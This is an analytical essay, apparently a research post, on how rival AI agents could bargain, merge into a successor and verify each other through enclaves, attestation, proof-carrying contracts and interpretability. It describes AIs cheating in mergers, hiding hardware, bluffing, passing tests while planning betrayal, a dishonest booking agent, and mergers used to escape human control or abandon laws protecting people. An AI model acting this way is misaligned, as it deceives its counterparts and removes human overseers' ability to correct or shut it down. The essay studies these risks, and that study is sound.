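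The successor's program should therefore penalize attacks after the merger as well as failure to transfer resources. But the penalty would tempt D to withhold some resources too, because if D could stage an attack that seemed to come from R, all the remaining yield would go to D's goals.

A program can copy itself to any suitable machine, which may make cheating easier for AIs than for people. One participant in the later discussions said that nearly every business deal he had seen involved some cheating, with a new method each time. Another replied that AIs could devise a very secure merging process without people inventing it for them. That may be true, but R would use the same intelligence to look for a way around it.

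Under the 35/65 split, D needs to be only about 94% sure that R has kept back too little to matter. If 70% of the yield went to D's goals, D would need to be 82% sure, and R would still get 3, more than the 2.7 it could get by fighting. R can therefore make up for imperfect inspection by offering D better terms, within limits.

The last step is to shut down the original agents, and either might cheat by staying on after the other has shut down. The successor can prevent this by switching both off, provided the agents have also given it the hardware they run on. The order then makes little difference, and an original agent would be dangerous only if it had a copy running on hardware it had not declared.

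Secrets can also obstruct an agreement before building starts. If R has a hidden military advantage, it will want better terms, but R may lose the advantage by proving that it exists. One suggestion in the forum discussions was that D could commit to giving R more if an agreed check confirmed the advantage, much like the conditional disclosure that DiGiovanni and Clifton studied. A sceptic replied that R reveals information just by claiming to have an advantage. R may prefer to fight if it is confident enough in its secret.

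### Growth that R cannot hand over

If R expects to grow because it has ordered a large supply of chips, it can transfer the order to the successor. R may be unable to transfer other sources of growth, such as an unusually good research team at its developer or a government's promise to supply the developer with cheap electricity. After R merged and shut down, the developer could train another agent with the same prospects.

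D might then be worse off than if it had never merged. Suppose a new agent appears in the second round with a 0.7 chance of beating the successor. It will insist on at least 63% of the yield, which leaves the successor with 37% at most. Only 65% of the successor's share goes to D's goals, so D gets at most about 24% of the yield. If D had stayed separate and faced R alone after R's rise, it would have had at least 27%.

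D could ask the developer to join the deal. The successor might take over the research team's work, or the developer might promise not to train a rival. But if the developer only promises, D faces the original commitment problem again, with the developer in R's place.

### Agents that answer to someone else

*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (Dai, 2019) considers AIs under human control. AI safety researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people shut it down or change how it works, and any successor it builds has to let them do the same. Dai wrote that such an AI seemingly could not merge with one that was not corrigible, or that was corrigible in a different way.

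If R's owner can rewrite the successor, D's 65% lasts only as long as that owner allows. If the owner cannot, R has used the merger to escape human control. The two owners could agree that any change needs both their signatures, but neither could then correct the system alone. If either owner could still shut it down alone, that owner could threaten to do so to get better terms.

Dai concluded that if the ability to merge gives AIs a competitive advantage, corrigible AIs may lose out to others that can merge freely. He thought any approach meant to keep safe AIs competitive would also have to preserve their ability to coordinate.

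In a sequel, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai described a way to lower coordination costs that leaves owners in charge. Copies of one AI that all serve the same person could run much larger parts of the economy than companies do now, without merging anyone's goals. This would not help R and D while they have different owners. One owner could buy the other's agent, but they would have to agree on a price, and the seller would have to trust the buyer to pay it.

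### Agents without explicit goals

Dai originally proposed averaging two utility functions, but today's AI systems are neural networks, which may not contain utility functions. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a 2023 forum question, argued that if they don't, AIs would be no better able than humans to merge their goals. It also compared AIs reading each other's code to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans.

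Dai answered that he expects AIs that improve themselves to end up with some stable, explicit statement of their values, because it would protect them from manipulation and make cooperation easier. Even without one, he said, AIs could negotiate and build a successor whose values were a compromise. He compared this to two people raising a child, but thought AIs would find it much easier and need far fewer resources. Another reply was that the successor could run both AIs' networks, have each one score a situation, and add the scores.

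Adding scores works only if each network can produce a score and the two scores are on comparable scales. D would also have to check that the scores from R's network reflected R's real values, which is the same problem as with brain scans. Dai's second answer is more promising because it does not depend on how the originals work inside. The agents must still be able to tell what the successor will value, and nobody can yet do this reliably for a large neural network. Dai also noted that AIs with simple values, such as making paperclips, would find merging easier. He considered this bad news for AI safety, since an AI that cared about everything people care about would be at a disadvantage.

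### People outside the merger

If AIs can merge, the result may be bad for people left out of the deal. The economist Robin Hanson compared humans in a world of far more capable machines to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly need a country where people respect the law and leave their property alone. Hanson thought people could live comfortably for a long time if the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected humans, so he favoured preserving present legal institutions.

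Dai replied in his 2019 post that merged AIs would have no disputes among themselves, so they would not need courts or property rights for their own sake. They would therefore have no self-interested reason to maintain the laws that protect people. He concluded that Hanson's plan would probably be futile to the extent that AIs can merge.

A later forum reply disputes the timing. The ability to coordinate is a matter of degree, and current AIs cannot merge. If it improves gradually, power will concentrate gradually, and people will be able to see the harm and respond before it becomes extreme. On this view, people will probably hand over control of the world when AIs coordinate only modestly better than humans. Agents with different goals and unequal power would still lose less by working within a legal system than by fighting, even if some of them cooperated unusually well.

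This is a good argument against expecting every AI to merge suddenly, but gradual improvement does not rule out an eventual merger. AIs also might not need to merge to endanger people. In his answer to the 2023 question, Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that the conquistadors took over large parts of the Americas while fighting one another.

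## Setting the successor's goals

A merger removes the parties that might break a deal, but the deal it enforces can still be lopsided. Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that a jointly built machine could serve only one party and still be efficient, since any change that helped the other party would hurt the first. R and D therefore have to agree on how much of the yield will go to each one's goals.

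### How timing sets the terms

A merger has to give each agent at least what it would expect to get by fighting. If R would win a fight with probability p, its share must be between 0.9p and 0.9p + 0.1. That range is 27% to 37% before R's rise and 63% to 73% after it.

R gets nothing extra for its expected growth if it merges early, because if the talks fail today, D will fight today and R will never reach the better odds. The terms would be different if D could not attack until the next round. Suppose R and D would split the first round's yield 35/65 while they waited. R would then want at least 6.02 from a merger today, the value of stalling worked out in the previous section, and D would want at least 0.65 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 3.08. R's share would have to be between 60% and 69%, even though it had not yet grown.

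R would therefore rather wait whenever waiting won't provoke an attack. Waiting might be safe if D is not ready to fight or does not know that R is about to grow. If R can hide its growth for one round, it gets at least 6.02 instead of at most 3.7. But D will fight once it puts the chance that R will grow above the 39% limit.

D can test R by proposing an immediate merger. If R's odds were going to stay at 0.3, R would face the same range next round and gain little by delaying. If R stalls, D should suspect that R is about to grow. The test is imperfect because R may have innocent reasons for delay, such as wanting to inspect the building site.

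### Why add the utilities

In Dai's original proposal, the successor maximises a weighted sum of the two agents' utilities:

U = w_R U_R + w_D U_D.

The numbers w_R and w_D are the goal weights. The standard argument for this form comes from *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955). *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) sets out Harsanyi's theorem for artificial agents. The theorem assumes that R, D and the successor all choose between risky options by comparing expected utility, using the same probabilities, and that the successor is indifferent between two options whenever R and D both are. The successor's utility must then be a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant that doesn't affect its choices.

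The weights can be read from a graph of R's expected payoff against D's. Each plan the successor could follow is a point on the graph. The successor can reach any point on the straight line between two plans by choosing between them at random, so the region of achievable payoffs is convex. On the region's outer edge, neither agent can gain unless the other loses. At any point on that edge, one can draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting into it, and the line's slope gives the weights for which the plan at that point is best.

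Rules other than a weighted sum can lead to choices that both agents dislike. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about building an AI that combines everyone's preferences, gives this as the reason to accept one. A successor that looked only at the smaller of the two final payoffs would choose 4 for each agent over a coin toss that gives one of them 10 and the other nothing, because the smaller payoff after the toss is always zero. But the toss is worth 5 on average to each agent, so both would prefer it. A successor that added the payoffs with equal weights would choose the toss.

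Mongin (1994) notes in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* that Amartya Sen and others objected when Harsanyi used the theorem to argue for utilitarianism, the moral view that one should maximise total welfare. R and D need no moral theory, because they only want a successor that wastes nothing. But the theorem does not help them choose the weights. It does not even give the weights a fixed meaning, because utility has no natural unit. R could multiply all its utilities by ten without changing any choice it would make on its own, but in the sum this would have the same effect as multiplying R's weight by ten.

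### When one side gets everything

Alexander imagined a merged AI that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Suppose the two original AIs value every unit of their product equally and one unit of resources makes one unit of either. If the successor spends a share x of its resources on paperclips, its weighted sum is

0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x.

The sum keeps rising as x rises, so the successor makes only paperclips. The thumbtack AI gets nothing, though it had a 40% chance of winning a war.

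R and D also value every unit equally. With weights of 35% and 65%, the successor would spend the whole yield on D's goals, and R would have done better by fighting. With equal weights, the successor would be indifferent between all splits. No weights would give it a reason to choose 35/65 over every other split.

The problem is less severe when some resources suit one goal better. In the earlier example, one region can produce 10 paperclips or 5 thumbtacks, and the other can produce 5 paperclips or 10 thumbtacks. With 60–40 weights, the successor uses each region for what it makes best and produces 10 of each. But it would do the same with any weight on paperclips between a third and two-thirds, and outside that range it would make only one product.

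One fix is to give the successor goals with diminishing returns, so that each extra unit counts for less. If utility is the logarithm of the share, the best split matches the weights, so 35/65 weights produce a 35/65 split. If utility is the square root of the share, 60/40 weights produce a split of about 69/31.

R and D do not have logarithmic goals themselves, so the successor would be more cautious than either of them. Suppose it could take a gamble with an even chance of multiplying the yield by 2.4 or by 0.4. The gamble would raise the average yield by 40%, and R and D would both want to take it, but the successor would refuse.

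Critch suggests making only a small change to the utilities, which would keep this drawback small. Suppose the last unit of yield counts for 10% less than the first, with a steady decline in between. A weight of about 49.2% for R then produces the 35/65 split. But the split becomes very sensitive to the weights. R gets nothing with a weight below 47.4% and everything with a weight above 52.6%.

A lottery would avoid changing the goals. The successor could draw a random number at startup, with a 35% chance of serving only R's goals from then on and a 65% chance of serving only D's. This is worth 3.5 to R and 6.5 to D on average, and neither minds the risk. However, a successor with a single goal cannot benefit from putting each resource to its best use. In the two-region example, an even lottery yields an average of 7.5 units of each product instead of 10. The losing agent's owner would also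 have a strong reason to interfere with the successor.

The successor could instead keep separate budgets, spending 35% of the yield on R's goals and 65% on D's, as the previous section assumed. R and D can then negotiate directly over shares rather than over weights. Strict budgets waste as much as the lottery when resources differ, but the successor could avoid this by trading resources between the two budgets. It would also need a rule for how much each budget contributes to shared needs, such as defending the resource against outsiders.

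### When the agents disagree about the future

Harsanyi's theorem requires everyone to use the same probabilities. Critch worked out what an efficient successor must do when the two parties have different beliefs and keep them after learning each other's.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the result with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets 30 units of utility from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet even though neither cares about the colour itself.

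A robot that gives Alice and Bob fixed weights cannot carry out this bet. If Alice's weight is between one-third and two-thirds, the robot always cuts the cake in half. If her weight is higher, she always gets the whole cake, and if it is lower, Bob does. At the boundaries the robot is indifferent between two of these choices, but Critch and Russell show that it still cannot give both Alice and Bob an expected utility of 27.

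The general rule follows from planning ahead. Before anything happens, the successor maximises the weighted sum of what R expects according to R's beliefs and what D expects according to D's. R's expectation is an average over everything the successor might observe, and each observation o counts in proportion to P_R(o), the probability that R gave it. D's works the same way. Once the successor has observed o, it has to maximise

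w_R P_R(o) E_R[U_R | o] + w_D P_D(o) E_D[U_D | o],

where E_R[U_R | o] is the utility that R would expect after learning o. The successor therefore multiplies each agent's weight by the probability that the agent gave to what happened. The agent that predicted events better gains weight.

Suppose R and D start with weights of 35% and 65%, and two chip factories are due to open. R thinks each has an 80% chance of opening on time, D thinks each has a 40% chance, and both treat the two openings as independent. Suppose also that both agents' goals have logarithmic returns, so that the shares equal the weights.

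| Factories that open on time | R's weight × R's probability | D's weight × D's probability | R's new share | D's new share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.35 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.224 | 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.104 | 68% | 32% |
| Only the first, or only the second | 0.35 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.056 | 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.156 | 26% | 74% |
| Neither | 0.35 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.014 | 0.65 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.234 | 6% | 94% |

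By their own beliefs, R expects an average share of 52% and D expects 74%, so each thinks it has a better deal than a fixed 35/65 split. If their goals were linear, as in the running example, they would bet the whole yield.

### Does power shift again inside the successor?

If both factories open on time, D's share falls from 65% to 32%, about what it would have been if D had stayed separate and bargained with R after R's rise. But D accepted this risk because it expected to gain on average, and after the merger D no longer exists as a separate agent that could start a fight.

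The successor has no reason to resist the change either. Critch shows that the successor acts like a single agent that is unsure which of two worlds it is in. In one, R's beliefs are true and R's goals are the right ones to pursue, and in the other the same holds for D. Such an agent treats moving weight from D to R as learning from evidence about which world it is in.

People outside the successor may still object. Critch and Russell warn that such a contract depends on the parties remaining willing to uphold it after the bets are settled. D's owner might have welcomed the deal when D's share was 65% but want to shut the successor down once that share has fallen to 32%.

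Even modest disagreements about probabilities can shift a lot of weight from one agent to the other over time. Suppose the successor observes 100 similar events, and R gave each an 80% chance while D gave each a 70% chance. If 80 of them occur, R's weight rises from 35% to about 88%. The agents could agree on a minimum weight for each side, but they would have to give up some bets that both wanted to make.

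They should also ask why they disagree. If D knows that R has seen evidence D has not, D should revise its beliefs before betting against R. Critch suggests that one party might give up some weight in exchange for the other's information. Pitis makes a related criticism of a later version of the bet-settling approach. He argues that if the successor knows more than either party, settling their bets leaves the group worse off than it could have been, so the parties should try to agree on probabilities first.

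Pitis finds that differences in patience also shift the weights. If R's discount factor is 0.9 and D's is 0.8, R's weight relative to D's grows by an eighth each round. After ten rounds, weights that started equal would be about 76% for R and 24% for D, even if neither had become stronger or made a better prediction.

He illustrates the problem with fixed weights using a person who values both work and play. Play is worth a lot today and much less tomorrow, while work is worth nearly as much tomorrow as today. The best plan is to play today and work from then on, which is worth 3.2, compared with 3.0 for working every day. But if the person gives work and play equal weight again each morning, they choose to play for one more day every time, never work, and end up with 1.0. A successor that shifts weight towards the more patient goal carries out the original plan.

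### Bluffing and secrets

The terms of a merger depend on who would win a fight, so both agents have a reason to exaggerate their strength beforehand. Critch lists this among the unsolved problems of his approach, along with the possibility that agents will misreport their beliefs.

Suppose R would win a fight with probability 0.3 and could get 32% by being honest. If R persuades D that the probability is 0.4, both would accept any share for R between 36% and 46%, and R might get 41%. If D does not believe R and R refuses to back down, they fight and R gets 27% on average. Bluffing is therefore worthwhile if R thinks D is more than about 36% likely to believe it, which gives D good reason to doubt R's claims even when they are true.

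R may be unable to prove that it has an advantage without losing it. Suppose R has found a flaw in D's security that raises R's chance of winning to 0.5, while D still believes it is 0.3. R will not accept less than 45%, and D will not offer more than 37%. If R shows D the flaw, D can repair it and R's chance falls back to 0.3.

The conditional disclosure described earlier could help if D first commits not to use what it learns. Alternatively, R and D could build a temporary evaluator together, under the same supervision as the successor. It would examine both sides' secrets, report only the odds and then erase itself. D could still infer from the odds that a flaw existed and break off the talks to look for it, so both agents would have to bind themselves to merge on the evaluator's terms before it reported.

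A bet might also make a deal possible when each agent sincerely overrates itself. In the earlier case, where each put its own chance of winning at 0.6, no fixed split could give both the 5.4 they expected from war. But the successor could run a simulated conflict and spend the whole yield on the winner's goals. Each agent would value this at 6, so both would prefer it to war. They would have to agree that the simulation had the same odds as a real conflict, which may be no easier than agreeing on the odds themselves.

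### Choosing a point in the range

Even if R and D agree on the odds, they still have to choose a share for R between 27% and 37%. Alexander's rule, which sets the mix by each side's chance of victory, would give R 30%.

In 1950, John Nash proposed a different rule, which chooses the outcome that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over what each would get if the talks failed. He proved that it is the only rule that meets four conditions. It never chooses an outcome when another would be better for both parties, it treats parties in identical positions alike, it does not depend on the units of utility, and removing options it would not have chosen does not change its choice. For R and D, it divides the surplus equally and gives R 32%. After the rise, it would give R 68%, while Alexander's rule would give R 70%.

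In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky dropped Nash's last condition, partly so that a party would not be worse off when its opportunities improved. Under their rule, each party receives the same fraction of its largest possible gain. In the running example, R and D could each gain at most 1, so this rule also gives R 32%.

The two rules can disagree when the parties' utility functions have different shapes. Suppose both get nothing if the talks fail, R values every unit equally, and D's utility is the square root of its share. Nash's rule gives R two-thirds of the resource, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives it about 62%. The agents would then have to bargain over which rule to use, but the choice would change R's share by only about five percentage points.

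Both rules are sensitive to threats because they start from the fallback. Suppose R builds a weapon that would destroy half the resource in any war, instead of a tenth. Fighting would then be worth 1.5 to R and 3.5 to D. Both fallbacks are worse, but D's has fallen further, so both rules now give R 40% instead of 32%, even though R would prefer not to use the weapon.

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a forum post by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, examines this problem in a rule called the CoCo value. For two players who can pay each other, the rule starts from a fallback in which each tries to do as well as possible relative to the other, then divides the gains from cooperation equally. This rewards players for inventing worse threats. If one player acquires an action that costs it nothing to use and the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, the first player can demand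 $500 for not using it.

Diffractor suggests a fallback in which each side does what is best for itself given what the other is doing, so neither acts just to hurt the other. If the talks failed, R would get 2.7 by fighting without its weapon and only 1.5 by using it, so the weapon would no longer affect the split and R's share would go back to 32%.

There may be many such fallbacks, though, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose one or to extend the method to more than two parties. One reader objected that agents would have a reason to change their preferences before the talks in order to get a better fallback. An agent that can bind itself to a program might also commit to using the weapon, which would make the threat credible.

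In a later proposal by the same writer, the fallback serves mainly to limit what each side can demand. The proposal neutralises threats to destroy a fixed amount of the other side's utility regardless of what that side does. A threat to punish only unwelcome choices can still benefit the threatener, but the benefit depends on what the threatener would gain from compliance and does not keep growing as the threat becomes more severe.

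### Networks without a separate utility function

All of these rules assume that each agent has a utility function that can be put into the calculation. A reader of *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* objected that even if an advanced AI behaved as though it had a utility function, the function might be hidden somewhere in a neural network and very hard to write down.

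Dai replied that nobody would need to write it down. The AIs could isolate the parts of their networks that encode their goals and build a successor that maximised a weighted average of those parts' outputs. He conceded that the AIs would probably have to inspect those parts to negotiate the weights, because otherwise R could raise its influence by supplying a network that gave larger numbers.

The goals might also be too entangled with the rest of a network to isolate. Dai doubted that this would stop mergers in the long run. He expected some AIs with cleanly separable goals to be nearly as intelligent as the others and to outcompete them because they could merge. This argument requires that separable goals reduce ability only slightly and that merging is a large advantage. It also describes competition among many AIs over time, so it does not help R and D if their goals are entangled and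 they have only one round to merge.

R and D could instead train a successor together and bargain over a written specification for its behavior, an example from *A high-level model of AI bargaining*. They would not have to extract utility functions or put them on a common scale. They could write the budgets into the specification, which would also avoid the problem with linear goals.

The same post suggests that an AI could partly commit early by putting strong norms of impartial bargaining into a specification that others can audit. R and D might agree on such norms first and use them to settle details later, but they would still have to agree on their shares before R's rise.

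A written specification cannot cover every case, and training may not produce a successor that follows it. If the specification gives R 32% and D 68%, each share is five percentage points more than the agent would expect from fighting. If the successor makes mistakes or interprets vague passages unfavorably, D would have done better to fight if it ends up with less than 63%, and R if it ends up with less than 27%.

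## What existing systems can verify and enforce

Many of the remedies described so far require D to check a machine that R controls, or one that the two agents share. D might want to know which software is running on the machine, what that software will do, and whether it will stay in charge of the resources it is supposed to control. Answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. D might confirm that R is running a particular neural network but not know how the network will act after R's rise. Or D might be certain that a payment program always pays D 65%, then lose everything when R seizes the machine.

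### Which software is running

Whoever controls an ordinary computer can make it misreport which program it is running, so a distant party can't rely on its report. Some processors therefore contain a secure enclave, an isolated area for sensitive code and data. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, a notice about research on breaking enclaves, an enclave is meant to protect its contents even from an attacker who controls all of the machine's other software.

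An enclave can also produce a remote attestation, a hardware-backed report to an outside party of which software the machine is running. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use this to show that an AI agent's answers have gone through a safety filter:

1. The developer publishes the code of the filter and of a program that applies it to an agent.
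2. The enclave loads this program and computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
3. The developer loads its private agent into the program.
4. For each answer, the hardware signs a report containing the fingerprint and a hash of the question and answer. The manufacturer or cloud company vouches for the signing key.
5. The user checks the signature, computes the fingerprint of the published code, and confirms that both hashes match.

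In tests, every altered filter, report and answer failed the check. The enclave made responses take about a third longer and needed a machine that cost 18 times as much, though still only 19 cents an hour.

The attestation proves that the filter ran, but the filter caught only 54% of unsafe content in one test. A dishonest developer can also study the published filter to find ways around it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising their system as proof of safety.

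Attestation would suit the two-line program that leaves D 65% of the yield, because D can read that program and compute its fingerprint. It is less useful for checking that R is not secretly training a stronger successor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), drawing on an earlier report, noted that enclaves on AI chips did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips. Training a leading model takes hundreds or thousands of chips.

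### How the hardware guarantee fails

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that an attestation's value depends on the enclave's design, an up-to-date list of approved fingerprints and trust in the manufacturer. A flaw in the enclave can leak its secrets. An outdated list may include a program with a known bug. Anyone who controls the manufacturer's keys could vouch for an enclave that does not exist.

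The Hacker News (2025) reported in October that an attack called TEE.fail used less than $1,000 of ordinary electronics to extract secret keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker could run AI software outside any enclave while falsely attesting that it was protected. The attack came weeks after two others. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to fix the problem.

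The attacker needs physical access to the machine, as SecurityWeek notes. This may reassure a customer who rents a server from a large cloud company, but it does not protect D if R or R's developer owns the hardware. D would want the machine in a building that neither side controls, and evidence that the reports come from that machine. Under Tim Freeman's method, in which both agents build the machine together, D could watch for tampering, but both agents would still have to trust the chips.

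### Inspecting an invention without taking it

Enclaves can also help with trades in secrets. An inventor has to show an idea to a buyer to prove its worth, but a buyer who has seen the idea may no longer need to pay for it. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of John Harrison, the English clockmaker who solved the problem of finding longitude at sea but waited decades for his full reward after revealing his clock.

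In one proposal, the inventor and the buyer each send an AI agent into an enclave. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, and the two bargain over a price. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the inventor. If either refuses, the enclave deletes the whole session, so the buyer's agent cannot take the invention out.

Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the buyer's investment and 40 if the inventor develops it alone. Without the enclave, the inventor reveals nothing and gets 40. With it, the agents split the extra 60 equally, so the buyer pays the inventor 70 and keeps 30.

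The agents may make mistakes, so the buyer sets a maximum price and the inventor's agent rejects offers that are too low. In one calculation, setting a maximum price let the buyer tolerate errors up to 50% larger and still expect a profit.

To guard against insecure hardware, Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among enclaves from several providers, so that stealing it would require several providers to collude. This works only while the providers would gain less by stealing the secret than they expect to lose in penalties. If an invention is worth more than the expected penalties, the inventor should reveal only part of it.

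R and D could use such an enclave as the temporary evaluator described in the previous section. R could show D's agent a flaw in D's security, and if the talks failed, the enclave would delete what the agent had learned. But in that example the flaw raised R's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.5, an increase worth 1.8 units, or almost a fifth of the resource. Secrets that could decide a conflict are among the most valuable, so they are among the hardest to protect this way.

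### A proof for every action

The NDAI trade is over in one session, but a longer contract has to govern what an agent does while it is in force. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) proposes requiring an agent to prove, before each action, that the action complies with the contract.

The agent runs inside a sealed environment called the Airlock. It can affect the outside world only by requesting operations from the Airlock, such as making a payment or sending a document. The Airlock's software is open, and both parties use remote attestation to confirm that the right version is running.

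In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract limits spending to €2,000 including fees, allows the agent to send the passport only to the consulate, and requires every hotel to be rated at least 7 out of 10 by an AI model that both sides chose beforehand. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee.

In the example, the agent is not entirely honest:

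| The agent's request | Result |
|---|---|
| Book the Belvedere, a hotel that pays the agency a commission | Refused, because the hotel has no rating |
| Rate the Belvedere, then rate it again | 5 out of 10 both times, because the first rating stands |
| Book the Aurora, which has a rating of 8, for €900 | Booked |
| Send the passport to an address from an email | Refused, because the address is not the consulate's |
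| Collect the fee while the visa is pending | Refused |
| Collect the fee once the visa and all three nights are confirmed | €300 paid, without further approval from the family |

The Airlock rejects these requests because the agent cannot prove a false statement, so it does not have to detect the commission or identify the email as a trick. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the Airlock ends the contract and refunds the €300.

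Before each operation, the Airlock itself writes the statement that the agent must prove. Let C(s) mean that situation s satisfies the contract. The Airlock also has a model of the operation, which lists every situation s′ that could arise while the operation runs. Leaving aside some technical conditions, the agent has to prove that

for every s that satisfies C and fits what the agent can see, and every s′ that could follow from s, C(s′) is true.

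Suppose the agent has already committed €900 and wants to make another booking that costs at most m euros, including fees. Total spending could then reach 900 + m, so the agent has to prove that 900 + m ≤ 2,000, which it can do for any booking up to €1,100. The contract does not need a separate limit for each night, and the agent can change its plans as it goes.

The agent supplies a proof, which may be hard to find but is easy to check with a small program called a proof checker. The agent can get the proof from another AI system, since only the proof's correctness matters. Program equilibrium requires one agent to work out what another's program will do, whereas the Airlock does not examine the agent's internals.

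Ciliberto and colleagues proved that, under stated assumptions, the contract's conditions hold throughout, whatever the agent requests and even if the agent is malicious. They also proved that the Airlock pays the fee only if the agent has met the contract's goal. They wrote their definitions and proofs in Lean, the proof-checking language that Duclaux and colleagues also used.

### What the proofs leave to trust

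The parties still have to trust the Airlock's software, including the proof checker, and the models of the operations. If the booking service can add a fee that its model leaves out, spending may exceed €2,000 even if every proof is correct.

The Airlock's records may also fail to match what happens in the world. A booking confirmation shows that the hotel accepted the booking, but the hotel could still give the room to someone else. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit for data from the web. A system can prove that a weather report came from a particular site, but not that the report is accurate.

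The contract may be badly written. If it requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, the agent could satisfy every condition and still arrange a useless trip. A hotel might also word its description to get a high rating from the AI model.

No one has yet tested how well the system works in practice. Ciliberto and colleagues leave open whether people can write suitable contracts and whether agents can find proofs quickly enough and at an acceptable cost. If an agent finds no proof, it leaves the task unfinished without breaking any rule.

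This matters for R and D, because R could deprive D of its share by never requesting the payment. The contract could instead have the Airlock's own control routine, which runs between the agent's requests, pay D. Even then, the payment service might fail to complete the transfer.

### What a neural network will do

If D had a copy of R's weights, it could run the network on any input it chose, but it could not try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^470 possible inputs of just 100 fragments. Unlike the two-line program, the weights also contain no line in which D could read a goal or promise.

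Leskelä (2020), in *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, argues that early writers on AI safety expected advanced AIs to have elegant designs that other AIs could read, but training has produced systems that may be as opaque to each other as human brains are. Leskelä compares reading such a system to predicting a salamander's next move from a map of its neurons, and adds that researchers have struggled to simulate even a worm with 302 neurons.

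A reader objected that biologists know which of the worm's neurons are connected but not how strong the connections are. D could have the equivalent of both for an AI. Another reader suggested that AIs could therefore test each other by simulating situations in which the other could betray them.

Such tests could in principle give D the roughly 94% assurance it needs to accept the 35/65 split. If R passed 50 independent tests that were just like the real situation, D could be 95% confident that R's chance of breaking the deal was below about 6%. Remote attestation could confirm that R was still running the network that passed the tests.

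As with any test of a program, though, passing means little if R can tell the test from a real opportunity. This will be hard to prevent, because once R has gained power, it will have more chips and know things that D could not have put into the tests.

R's past conduct has the same weakness. Leskelä notes that when stakes are rising, most agents would want to be honest at first, whatever they planned to do later. A reader replied that if early honesty proved little, fewer agents would bother with it, which would make it better evidence again. That effect seems too weak to rely on when R stands to gain 2.8 units from one betrayal.

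Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, can give D further evidence. Researchers can find patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts, and can sometimes change a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening those patterns. These methods might reveal that R was planning to deceive D in a given test. They do not guarantee how R will act on unexamined inputs, and failing to find a plan does not prove there is none. An AI's written reasoning can also reveal deception, but Ciliberto and colleagues point out that its value depends on how much of it is visible and whether it is faithful.

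Some networks are easier to understand because their designers built them from separate parts with clear functions. Leskelä doubts this would be enough, since an agent could use trustworthy parts for an untrustworthy purpose. But one reader thought advanced AIs might find it easier to scrutinise each other than to hide their intentions. If so, D's best chance is to inspect R before the rise, while the two have similar abilities.

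R could also appoint a simpler agent to bargain for it, perhaps one that R trained only for that purpose while D watched. D might understand this delegate much better than it understands R. But the delegate would probably need a more capable system to carry out the agreement, and D would then have to trust that system.

### Whether the program stays in charge

A program that D fully understands is of little use if someone can switch it off. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes proof that a particular agent produced an output from proof that the agent is independent of its host, the party that runs its computer. Hosts have abused their control, for instance by impersonating their own AI agents for money.

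Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent that attaches to each decision a proof that the host did not invent or alter it. Adding proofs to calls to outside AI services typically made those calls take less than three times as long. The host can still delay or suppress a decision, and the researchers describe full independence as a goal for future work.

Blockchains reduce dependence on a single host. Many computers run the same program, called a smart contract, and agree on the result, so the contract can hold money and release it on stated conditions even if some of the computers fail or cheat. Bitcoin has run for more than a decade without a major outage. Allen and colleagues explain that blockchains, unlike enclaves, do not normally keep data secret.

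AI agents already use blockchains, but mostly for tiny sums. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey that now includes data up to September 2026, counted 432,913 payments, totaling $130,171, through one system for AI agents on the Base blockchain. Half were for about a tenth of a cent or less. Most of the money moved on a single day, when many accounts were passing the same funds along. Monthly payments fell from 240,098 in March 2026 to 1,098 in August. The count leaves out payments by other routes and on other blockchains.

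The survey also found 530,266 entries in a shared registry of agent identities. Anyone can register, and the registration patterns suggest that many people did so in the hope of free tokens. On one blockchain, 54 addresses had registered an average of more than 33 agents each. Such an entry gives D a name for R but no reason to trust R, and R could register under a new name after breaking a deal.

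A smart contract could hold R's bond if R had enough digital money. The payments so far show that the software works, but not that it could secure a bond worth more than a fifth of a valuable resource. The contract would also need a reliable way to detect that R had attacked D. If R became strong enough to control most of the computers that run the blockchain, it might be able to rewrite the result.

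If R and D made a mistake in a contract that nobody can stop, they might be unable to correct it. Allen and colleagues also warn that combining AI with blockchains could produce autonomous agents that people cannot shut down.

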